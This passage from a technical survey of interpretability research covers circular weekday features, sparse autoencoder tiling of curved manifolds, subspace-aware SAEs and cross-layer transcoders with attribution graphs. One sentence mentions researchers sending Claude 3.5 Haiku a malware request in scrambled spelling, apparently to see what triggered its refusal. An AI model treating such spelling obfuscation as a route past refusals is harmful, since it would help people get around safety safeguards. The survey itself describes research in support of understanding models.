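In the two stronger models, the researchers fitted a projection from the activation at the day's token to an ideal circle. They then moved the projected point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the layer's whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the point to other places in the plane, inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

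That projection had been fitted using labelled examples, so the researchers repeated the test with the plane from the SAE groups. They measured each edit by the model's raw score for the original answer minus its raw score for the new one, so a negative number means that the edit worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, where they had found the plane, the SAE plane scored −2.01 and the fitted projection −2.58. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the fitted one 0.03, so the SAE plane was more robust to the change of layer.

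### Adding two days

Suppose the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and day $\alpha$ sits at the point

$$c(\alpha)=\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Each day is then a turn of 2π/7, about 51 degrees, from the one before. Adding two days is a turn of 4π/7, about 103 degrees:

$$c(\alpha+2)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{4\pi}{7} & -\sin\frac{4\pi}{7}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{4\pi}{7} & \cos\frac{4\pi}{7}\end{pmatrix}c(\alpha)$$

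The same matrix works for every day, with no special rule for the end of the week. Saturday is day 5, at an angle of 10π/7, and a turn of 4π/7 brings it to 14π/7, a full circle, which is Monday.

With seven separate latents, adding two days requires a lookup table in which Monday activates Wednesday, Tuesday activates Thursday, and so on. Each duration needs its own table, so the seven durations in the experiment require 49 entries. Even an accurate set of tables doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, or that the entry for Saturday follows the same rule as the entry for Monday. The tables also can't represent times between two days, which Mistral does represent. Engels and colleagues found that the activation for "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday on the circle, and the activation for "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday.

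The angles between an SAE's latent directions still contain the order of the days, but a list of the latents and their descriptions leaves it out. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* criticizes this omission and argues that the order is the interesting part of the finding, more than the days' similarity or their shared subspace. The decoder matrix contains the angles, but a huge matrix that nobody understands is no better as an explanation than the network's own weights.

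The interventions show that the models take the starting day from its angle, but they do not show that later layers perform the rotation. The matrix above also works only for a duration of two days. If the duration can vary, the network has to combine two angles, which requires multiplying their coordinates. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such algorithms in small models trained only on modular arithmetic.

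### Whether a plane is just two directions

Olah writes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that any multidimensional feature can probably be understood as a collection of one-dimensional ones. Researchers could therefore keep directions as the units and say that weekdays use two of them. But Olah gives two reasons why this may be unnatural. First, if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the model seems to represent a continuous quantity. Second, there may be no privileged choice of axes.

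The weekday circle illustrates the second reason. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, so a latent along that axis would be equally active for both and would have no sensible description. Choosing a different axis would only pair up different days. A ray from the centre to a particular point has a clear meaning, but there are infinitely many such rays. With the earlier coloured shapes, by contrast, one axis means colour and the other means shape, and each makes sense alone.

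If the seven days are all that need describing, seven rays and a table of the angles between them are also accurate. The plane is a shorter description, which matters if brevity is a criterion for a good unit.

Olah also points out that "linear representation" had come to cover two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The weekday circle is compatible with the second claim, which he considers much more important. He expects most interpretability work to adapt to multidimensional features with little change.

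### How an SAE covers a curve

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circle with four latents, two for each axis because latents cannot be negative, but adding more lowers the sparsity penalty. On a circle of radius 1, a point halfway between two of these latents needs an activity of about 0.71 from each, for a total penalty of 1.41. A fifth latent pointing straight at that point needs an activity of only 1. Further latents keep lowering the loss in the same way at other points, and each ends up active on a short arc, a pattern researchers call tiling.

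*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports tiling in SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on points from a circle, a simple manifold (a smooth curve or surface, possibly in many dimensions). Adding latents kept reducing the loss until there were dozens of them.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general version. If an SAE already has a perfect set of axes for a feature spread evenly over a sphere, adding any other direction in the same subspace lowers the expected loss, as long as the penalty is not too strong. Their proof covers the penalty on total activity but not TopK SAEs. A second result concerns a fixed limit on the number of active latents. If at most $k$ latents can be active for a feature with $d$ dimensions,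 and $k$ is less than $d$, the number of latents needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

With one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this lower bound in two dimensions and multiplies it by 32 in six.

Tiling is easily mistaken for feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for days of the week in general, and a larger one a latent for each day. If the network computes with the circle, then the circle is the unit in both cases, and the larger dictionary has only divided it into smaller pieces. A researcher comparing the two dictionaries could still conclude that the network has seven finer concepts that the small one missed.

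Latents that subdivide a circle are also unavailable for anything else. To estimate how much this could matter, Michaud and colleagues treat training as a budgeting problem. If feature $i$ occurs in a fraction $p_i$ of the inputs, and its loss is $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, the best SAE of size $N$ minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

If every feature is either present or absent, a second latent for the same feature is useless, so the $N$ latents go to the $N$ most common features. If a feature is curved, additional latents can keep reducing the loss on it. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$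 is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. In one of the paper's simulations, only the most common feature was curved, and an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this badly. For points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to be worrying. But real features, such as the circles that Engels and colleagues found, also vary in intensity, which spreads the points along the radius. When Michaud and colleagues included this variation, their SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Gemma Scope's SAEs also have few of the nearly parallel latents that runaway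 tiling should produce.

### Tests on a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs represent curved features in practice. They say an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it, as two axes do for a plane. If different latents reconstruct different regions, the manifold is tiled. Tiling can take the form of shattering, in which the regions barely overlap, or dilution, in which many redundant latents overlap and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

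They started with artificial data built from 48 known shapes, six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each data point was a sum of points from a few shapes in a 128-dimensional space. SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. Having fewer active latents shattered the shapes, and having more diluted them.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 latents active per token. For each manifold, they added latents to the reconstruction one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of what remained. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies, though it should have stopped at about that number if a compact group of latents had captured the manifold. They interpret this as dilution. On the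 curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

These results make it less likely that real SAEs learn the compact solution from Michaud and colleagues' more realistic toy data. They show that SAEs need more latents than dimensions, but not that they need millions, as in the runaway case.

Dilution also makes the curves harder to find. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but two latents that serve as perpendicular axes of the same plane have a similarity of zero. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together, using the Ising model from physics:

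$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is +1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often the latent is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures how far two latents depend on each other given the activity of the others. $J_{ij}$ is positive for latents that tend to be active together, such as axes of the same plane, and negative for latents that exclude each other, such as those for different arcs of a circle. A large positive or negative value therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold.

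The researchers tried this on three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising values and a simpler measure of co-activation sorted the nine latents most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to sort them. When the researchers applied the method to a whole dictionary, it recovered known manifolds, such as those for temperature and colours, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nonetheless call grouping latents after training "a workaround, not a solution".

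They also argue that curved features explain some known problems with SAEs. For example, two training runs can tile the same curve differently, so their latents disagree even though the underlying structure is the same. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that different seeds recover the same subspaces. Curvature cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Chanin and colleagues produced absorption without any curve, using four one-dimensional features at right angles.

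### Learning subspaces directly

Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the SAE from the start. In their version, SASA, each group has $r$ directions, and the whole group is either active or inactive. For an activation $h$, group $k$ computes $r$ numbers, $E_kh$. SASA keeps the $s$ groups whose vectors of numbers are longest, sets the others to zero, and adds up $D_kE_kh$ over the active groups to get the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises

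$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k\lVert D_kE_k\rVert_*$$

The limit on sparsity applies to groups, so a point halfway between two axes uses no more of it than a point on one of them. Training therefore no longer favors tiling. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. It shrinks unneeded directions in a group, so that a group of six can represent a feature that has fewer than six dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution for a single feature spread over a sphere puts the whole feature in one group, but they do not prove this for activations that mix several features.

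The main experiment compared SASA with three ordinary kinds of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. SASA used 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. The ordinary SAEs had the same total number of directions and the same number of active values.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
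| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Prediction quality after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families include weekdays, countries and animals. The identification test checked, for example, whether the activity of a unit that detects weekdays could be used to tell which day the text mentioned. SASA could use one group of six numbers, and the other methods could use up to six latents. The absorption scores for families count a whole SASA group as one unit but score ordinary latents individually, so part of SASA's gain may come from using bigger units. SASA still did better on the first-letter test, which scored single directions for every method.

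SASA does worse on the measures in the last two rows. A quality of 100% would mean that the model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the real activations. SASA falls short of that by 1.3 points and the best ordinary SAE by 0.3. SASA's interpretability score may be lower because a unit that holds several related values is harder to cover in a single description.

The researchers also steered Mistral 7B with SASA groups. Removing the month group from the activation reduced the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9% on prompts that called for one. On other prompts, adding a vector from the group raised that probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while vectors from other groups and random vectors of the same length never raised it above 8.3%. So the group affects the output as expected, but these tests only measured whether the model names a month at all, whereas Engels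 and colleagues' interventions changed which day it named.

SASA's groups do not always match irreducible features. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions of its six-dimensional space. A word is rarely both a weekday and a season, so by Engels and colleagues' definition this group looks more like a mixture of several features. In Mistral, the names of months are still split among eight groups, though that is far fewer than the 77 latents in an ordinary SAE.

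Results also depend on group size. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the size from six to two, mean absorption for concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the rate for the best ordinary SAE. The nuclear norm is meant to make the exact size less important, but it only partly succeeds. In tests on artificial data, it reduced the effective number of dimensions in groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above 1.

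### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a network computing with a curved feature. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

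The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. A linear probe can predict the count almost perfectly from the activation ($R^2$ of 0.985), even though the model doesn't represent it along a single direction. Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million together cover the curve, usually with two active at a time. Moving an activation to another count's position on the curve, by changing only those six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

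Gurnee and colleagues then traced how the model uses the curve. The model represents line width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each character count aligns with a slightly larger line width. An attention head responds according to the dot product of two vectors, so these heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish them. Later, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not.

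This computation would not work in one dimension, where a linear map can stretch or shift a point but not rotate it. Comparing the count with the width would amount to multiplying two numbers, and their product rises steadily, with no special value at the end of the line of text. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions along one dimension would also require some very long vectors. These computational constraints are stronger evidence that the feature has several dimensions than the shape of a plot is.

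Latents helped the researchers find all this, after they had first tried probes and interventions without them and made little progress. They regard latents and curves as two descriptions of the same structure, and say that describing it with latents imposes a "complexity tax" by dividing it into many small pieces and interactions. The geometric description avoids this, but it takes a lot of researchers' time and is hardest to apply where nobody knows in advance which quantity to look for. Latents can also easily mislead researchers. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, found that automatic labels for latents often miss the part the latents play in counting.

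### Choosing a subspace

These researchers all accept that a single direction is not always the right unit, even when a latent along it is easy to interpret. But researchers who allow larger units have to decide how large to make them. The character count is a single quantity, so its curve has one dimension, but the curve bends through a six-dimensional subspace. Six is a cut-off that leaves out 5% of the variance. Olah had warned in Anthropic's update that the part left out may not be noise, because it may be necessary to keep nearby points distinguishable. The weekdays take two dimensions, or three if their intensity counts. With SASA, researchers have to set a maximum size before training.

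The other assumption is that the network uses the subspace as a unit. The interventions support this for weekdays, months and character counts. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds evidence from a small model trained to predict line breaks. Removing the counting subspace had no effect early in training, but had a growing effect as the curve formed. Such experiments are harder to interpret when several features share a subspace through superposition, because removing it can damage all of them. Gurnee and colleagues thought this was less of a problem in their case, since the character count is active on most tokens and other features are therefore less able to share its subspace.

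Most of the subspaces proposed by clustering or SASA have not yet been tested this way. Even a successful intervention would not show which weights wrote to the subspace, as in the earlier example of the picture and the caption. The methods that divide up the weights are meant to answer that question.

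## Cross-layer transcoder latents as units of computation

Researchers find both single directions and subspaces by looking at activations at one point in the network. Transcoders instead learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

### Predicting what a layer does

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, carried out the first thorough test of the idea. Their transcoder computes

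$$z(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i(x)$$

An SAE differs only in the first term of the loss, which compares its output with its own input.

Suppose researchers want to know how a latent in an SAE before an MLP layer affects a latent in another SAE after it. Thousands of neurons lie between the two, each with its own nonlinear response, so an influence measured on one input may not hold for another. For example, researchers might find that a latent for Polish surnames made a later latent activate on one input. They still wouldn't know whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish latent sometimes activates without the later one.

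A transcoder latent spans the nonlinear step, since its encoder vector reads the layer's input and its decoder vector writes to the layer's output. The direct effect of a latent on one in a later layer, at the same token, is then the earlier latent's activity multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input, so the effect varies only with the earlier latent's activity.

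Transcoder latents seem to be at least as easy to understand as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random latents of each kind from Pythia 410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders and SAEs on a larger scale, using automated scores. In one test, a language model read a written explanation of a latent and tried to pick out the passages that activated it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For latents from Pythia 160M, the language model was right 70.2% of the time with the SAE and 78.7% with the transcoder. But putting the transcoder into the network raised the prediction loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE's 1.10%.

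The researchers therefore added a "skip" connection, a single matrix that maps the layer's input straight to its output alongside the latents. This skip transcoder scored 80.9% and raised the loss by only 0.73%. On Gemma 2 2B, it scored 79.6%, compared with 75.8% for the SAE, and raised the loss about a third as much. But the skip matrix now does some of the layer's computation, and Paulo and colleagues left it for others to interpret. They also ran no experiments on circuits, the main reason for using transcoders. Absorption was about as common as in SAEs, unsurprisingly, because transcoders are also trained to keep few latents active.

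### One latent for many layers

When researchers train a separate transcoder for every layer, latents for the same concept tend to recur across layers. For instance, when a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a trace through per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. One likely cause is that the norm of residual stream activations grows from layer to layer in many models. To keep a piece of information from becoming too small relative to the rest, the network has to amplify it repeatedly, and each layer's transcoder represents that amplification with its own latent.

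Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge these repetitions. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer, $\ell$:

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The latent then has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. In a network with 18 MLP layers, a latent at layer 3 has 16 decoder vectors. The CLT reconstructs each MLP output by adding up what all the latents at that layer and earlier layers write to it:

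$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The norm in the second term is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a latent's decoder vectors. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty for a strongly active latent is about 1 however large its output is.

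A shared latent can have a much lower penalty than several separate ones. Suppose the transcoder has to write a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers, and set $c$ and the activity to 1. Ten separate latents have a total penalty of 10 × tanh(1), or about 7.6. A single latent that writes to all ten layers has a joined length of √10, about 3.2, so its penalty is tanh(3.2), just under 1. Training therefore favours replacing the chain with one early latent that writes directly to all the layers. In the CLT's graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the whole chain collapses into latents at layer 1. The average path from input to output has 2.3 steps in that graph, compared with 3.7 in the graph from per-layer transcoders.

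The extra decoders give a CLT for an 18-layer network about nine times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless found that CLTs did as well or better with the same training compute, because they needed fewer latents.

"Circuit Tracing" describes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) trained on two Anthropic models: 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The CLTs had 300,000 to 10 million latents in total across all layers for 18L, and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. The largest 18L CLT averaged 88 active latents per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest Haiku CLT averaged 235 and had an error of 21.7%.

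### From replacement model to attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstructions for all the MLP outputs but keeps the original attention layers. With the largest CLT for 18L, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a replacement model that gives a different answer half the time is not close enough for studying how the original reached its answer. Small errors in early layers also give later latents inputs unlike any in their training data.

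For a given prompt, the researchers therefore build a closer copy, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each head takes from each token), the numbers by which it rescales activations before each layer, and the gap between each MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction of it. In the copy, they hold the attention patterns and rescaling numbers fixed and add the gaps back as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes.

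The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt, but this is not evidence of the latents' quality. If every latent stayed at zero, the error nodes would supply the entire MLP output and the match would still be exact.

The benefit is that the interactions between latents become linear. With its pattern fixed, attention only takes weighted sums, rescaling multiplies by a constant, and the residual stream adds things up. The one nonlinear step left is each latent's own threshold. A latent's input before the threshold is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is

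$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top}J_\ell\;W_{\text{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity, the sum covers the layers it writes to before the target reads, and $J_\ell$ is the fixed matrix that carries a vector from layer $\ell$ to the target through the residual stream and attention heads.

This small example uses a residual stream with two dimensions and ignores rescaling. A source latent at layer 1 has an activity of 2. For each unit of activity, it writes (1, 0) to the output of layer 1 and (0.5, 0.5) to the output of layer 2, which add up to (1.5, 0.5). A target latent at layer 3, on the same token, reads the direction (2, −1). The weight between them is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, so the edge is 2 × 2.5 = 5. If another latent contributes −1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the target's total input is 4. If the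 target's threshold is 1, this input exceeds it, and the target activates with a value of 4.

If the source were on an earlier token, its vector could reach the target only through attention. If a single head in layer 3 carried it, with an attention weight of 0.4 and a matrix that left the vector unchanged, the edge would be 0.4 × 5 = 2. The graph holds the 0.4 fixed and does not show why the head attended to that token.

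A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group latents that play the same role on that prompt into "supernodes". For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this completion. No automatic method grouped latents well enough, so people do it by hand.

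### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or first worked out that the state is Texas.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Separately, latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-city latents both activate latents that raise the score of the word "Austin" in the output. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps, although a shortcut operates alongside them.

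They fixed the labels and groups first, then checked this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, the capital-city latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-city latents, the model gave completions that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

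The Sacramento result is the most convincing, since the researchers changed only the intermediate step and got the answer the graph implied. Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The edges follow from fixed weights, so suppressing one latent will almost certainly reduce the activity of the latents it connects to directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is the effect further along the chain. The experimenters also often had to push latents well below zero to change the answer. If the graph had captured the whole mechanism, setting them to zero should have been enough.

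### How much the graphs explain

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that travels along paths with no error nodes. In one comparison, a CLT has a replacement score of 0.61, against 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, but their completeness scores are close, at 0.80 and 0.78. The replacement scores differ more because paths through the CLT are shorter and so have fewer places to pick up an error.

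Error nodes can predominate on unusual prompts. Haiku refused a request for malware that researchers had written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

The researchers also used interventions to test the graphs more generally. On 20 prompts, they switched off every latent in turn and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a good but imperfect guide to which effects would be large. The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly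 worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the activations better.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. So the method can show that a particular mechanism exists, but it is far from listing all of a model's mechanisms.

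### Lookup tables for addition

The circular representation of weekdays left open whether a network adds by rotating a point or by looking up answers in a table. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku calculates 36 + 59, their cross-layer transcoder represented the calculation as a set of lookup tables.

One path handles the last digits. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a latent that is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This latent promotes answers ending in 5. Another path uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum of about 92. Combining the two results gives 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact numbers, because 98 would fit 9 + 9, but suppressing the final 9 gave 91, when 6 +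 6 would suggest 92.

The tables are partly a consequence of how latents work. Before applying its threshold, a latent adds separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a latent activated on every pair that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two pairs add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If the first two pairs are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the latent would also activate on a pair that sums to 4 or 6. No single latent can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and the computation needs an intermediate step. The same restriction applies to the network's own neurons.

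Ameisen and colleagues mention concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found low-dimensional subspaces that track the last digits and sizes of numbers, and evidence of rotation within those subspaces. The two accounts may describe the same computation. Ameisen and colleagues say there is "no guarantee" that their latents divide the computation in the simplest way.

Latents can also be too specific to serve as general units. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, as a true unit for saying "during" would be. They found none, and latents became more specific as the dictionary grew. The same feature splitting affects SAEs. Grouping latents into supernodes addresses it, but the grouping has to be done separately for each prompt.

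Ideally, the units would have connections that hold for every prompt, like the 2.5 in the small example. A CLT provides such weights, but many are meaningless. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so their vectors overlap by chance, and two latents can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, even some of the largest positive weights connected such pairs. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at latents active on addition problems, most of the connections made sense. Elsewhere they found the general connections hard to understand, so most of their results are about single prompts.

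### Software and variants

CLTs soon spread beyond Anthropic. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced openly available CLTs and a joint report on circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a CLT to study how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another, which other researchers had already analysed without transcoders. The CLT recovered much interesting structure, but its account differed from the earlier one in places.

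The computing resources needed to train CLTs were an obstacle for academic groups. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library that covers every step from training a CLT to building attribution graphs. It divides the latents among several GPUs and compresses stored activations. The compression reduced the storage for one training run from about 20 terabytes to 4. They trained a CLT with 65,536 latents in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, about a million in total, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2.

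Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, changed how a CLT limits the number of active latents. With a penalty, nobody knows in advance how many will end up active. A fixed number per layer solves that problem but treats all layers alike, though the middle ones are much harder to reconstruct. Their method ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the strongest. They tested it on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 36 layers, with these results:

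| Method | Active latents per token | Variance left unexplained | Latents that stopped activating | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| Fixed number per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

Cross-Layer TopK gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 active latents and the last layer fewer than one on average. Because the total is fixed, the software can skip the inactive latents efficiently, and each training step ran 2.9 times as fast. But the reconstruction is only slightly better than with a fixed number of active latents per layer, and more than a quarter of the variance remains unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the dictionary reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance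 would take a dictionary about 75 times as large.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the graph back from a linear probe's score instead of from the next token. A model can recognise that a quotation is toxic and still predict a harmless next token, so a graph traced back from that token may reveal little about the recognition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the latents that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph reduced the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that appeared only in the next token's graph changed the token every time and left the score almost the same. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the probe's latents changed the token in a quarter of cases.

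Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied circuit tracing to Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes images, using per-layer transcoders rather than a CLT. It is hard to tell what a latent means when it activates on part of an image, so they mapped which regions the model's image encoder had attended to. Latents that combined visual and semantic concepts appeared only in the higher layers. However, they ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. Their results show that the circuits work in this modified model, which is weaker evidence about the original than the Dallas experiments provide.

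### The same steps as the original

By using transcoders, researchers concede that reconstructing an activation does not explain how the network computed it or what the network does with it next. Ameisen and colleagues say that SAEs are a poor choice for studying circuits because they "decompose representations rather than computations". Anthropic's researchers still call CLT latents "features", and argue that the word fits transcoders better than SAEs because it implies a role in the computation. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, but admit that the concept remains fuzzy.

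The new assumption is that the CLT, a wider and sparser substitute, computes its outputs in the same steps as the original, but training only checks that the MLP outputs match. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function that would give wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The CLT's Copenhagen graph may already depart from the original's steps, since it omits the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark latents that appears over several layers in the per-layer version.

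## How a transcoder circuit can differ from the network's own computation

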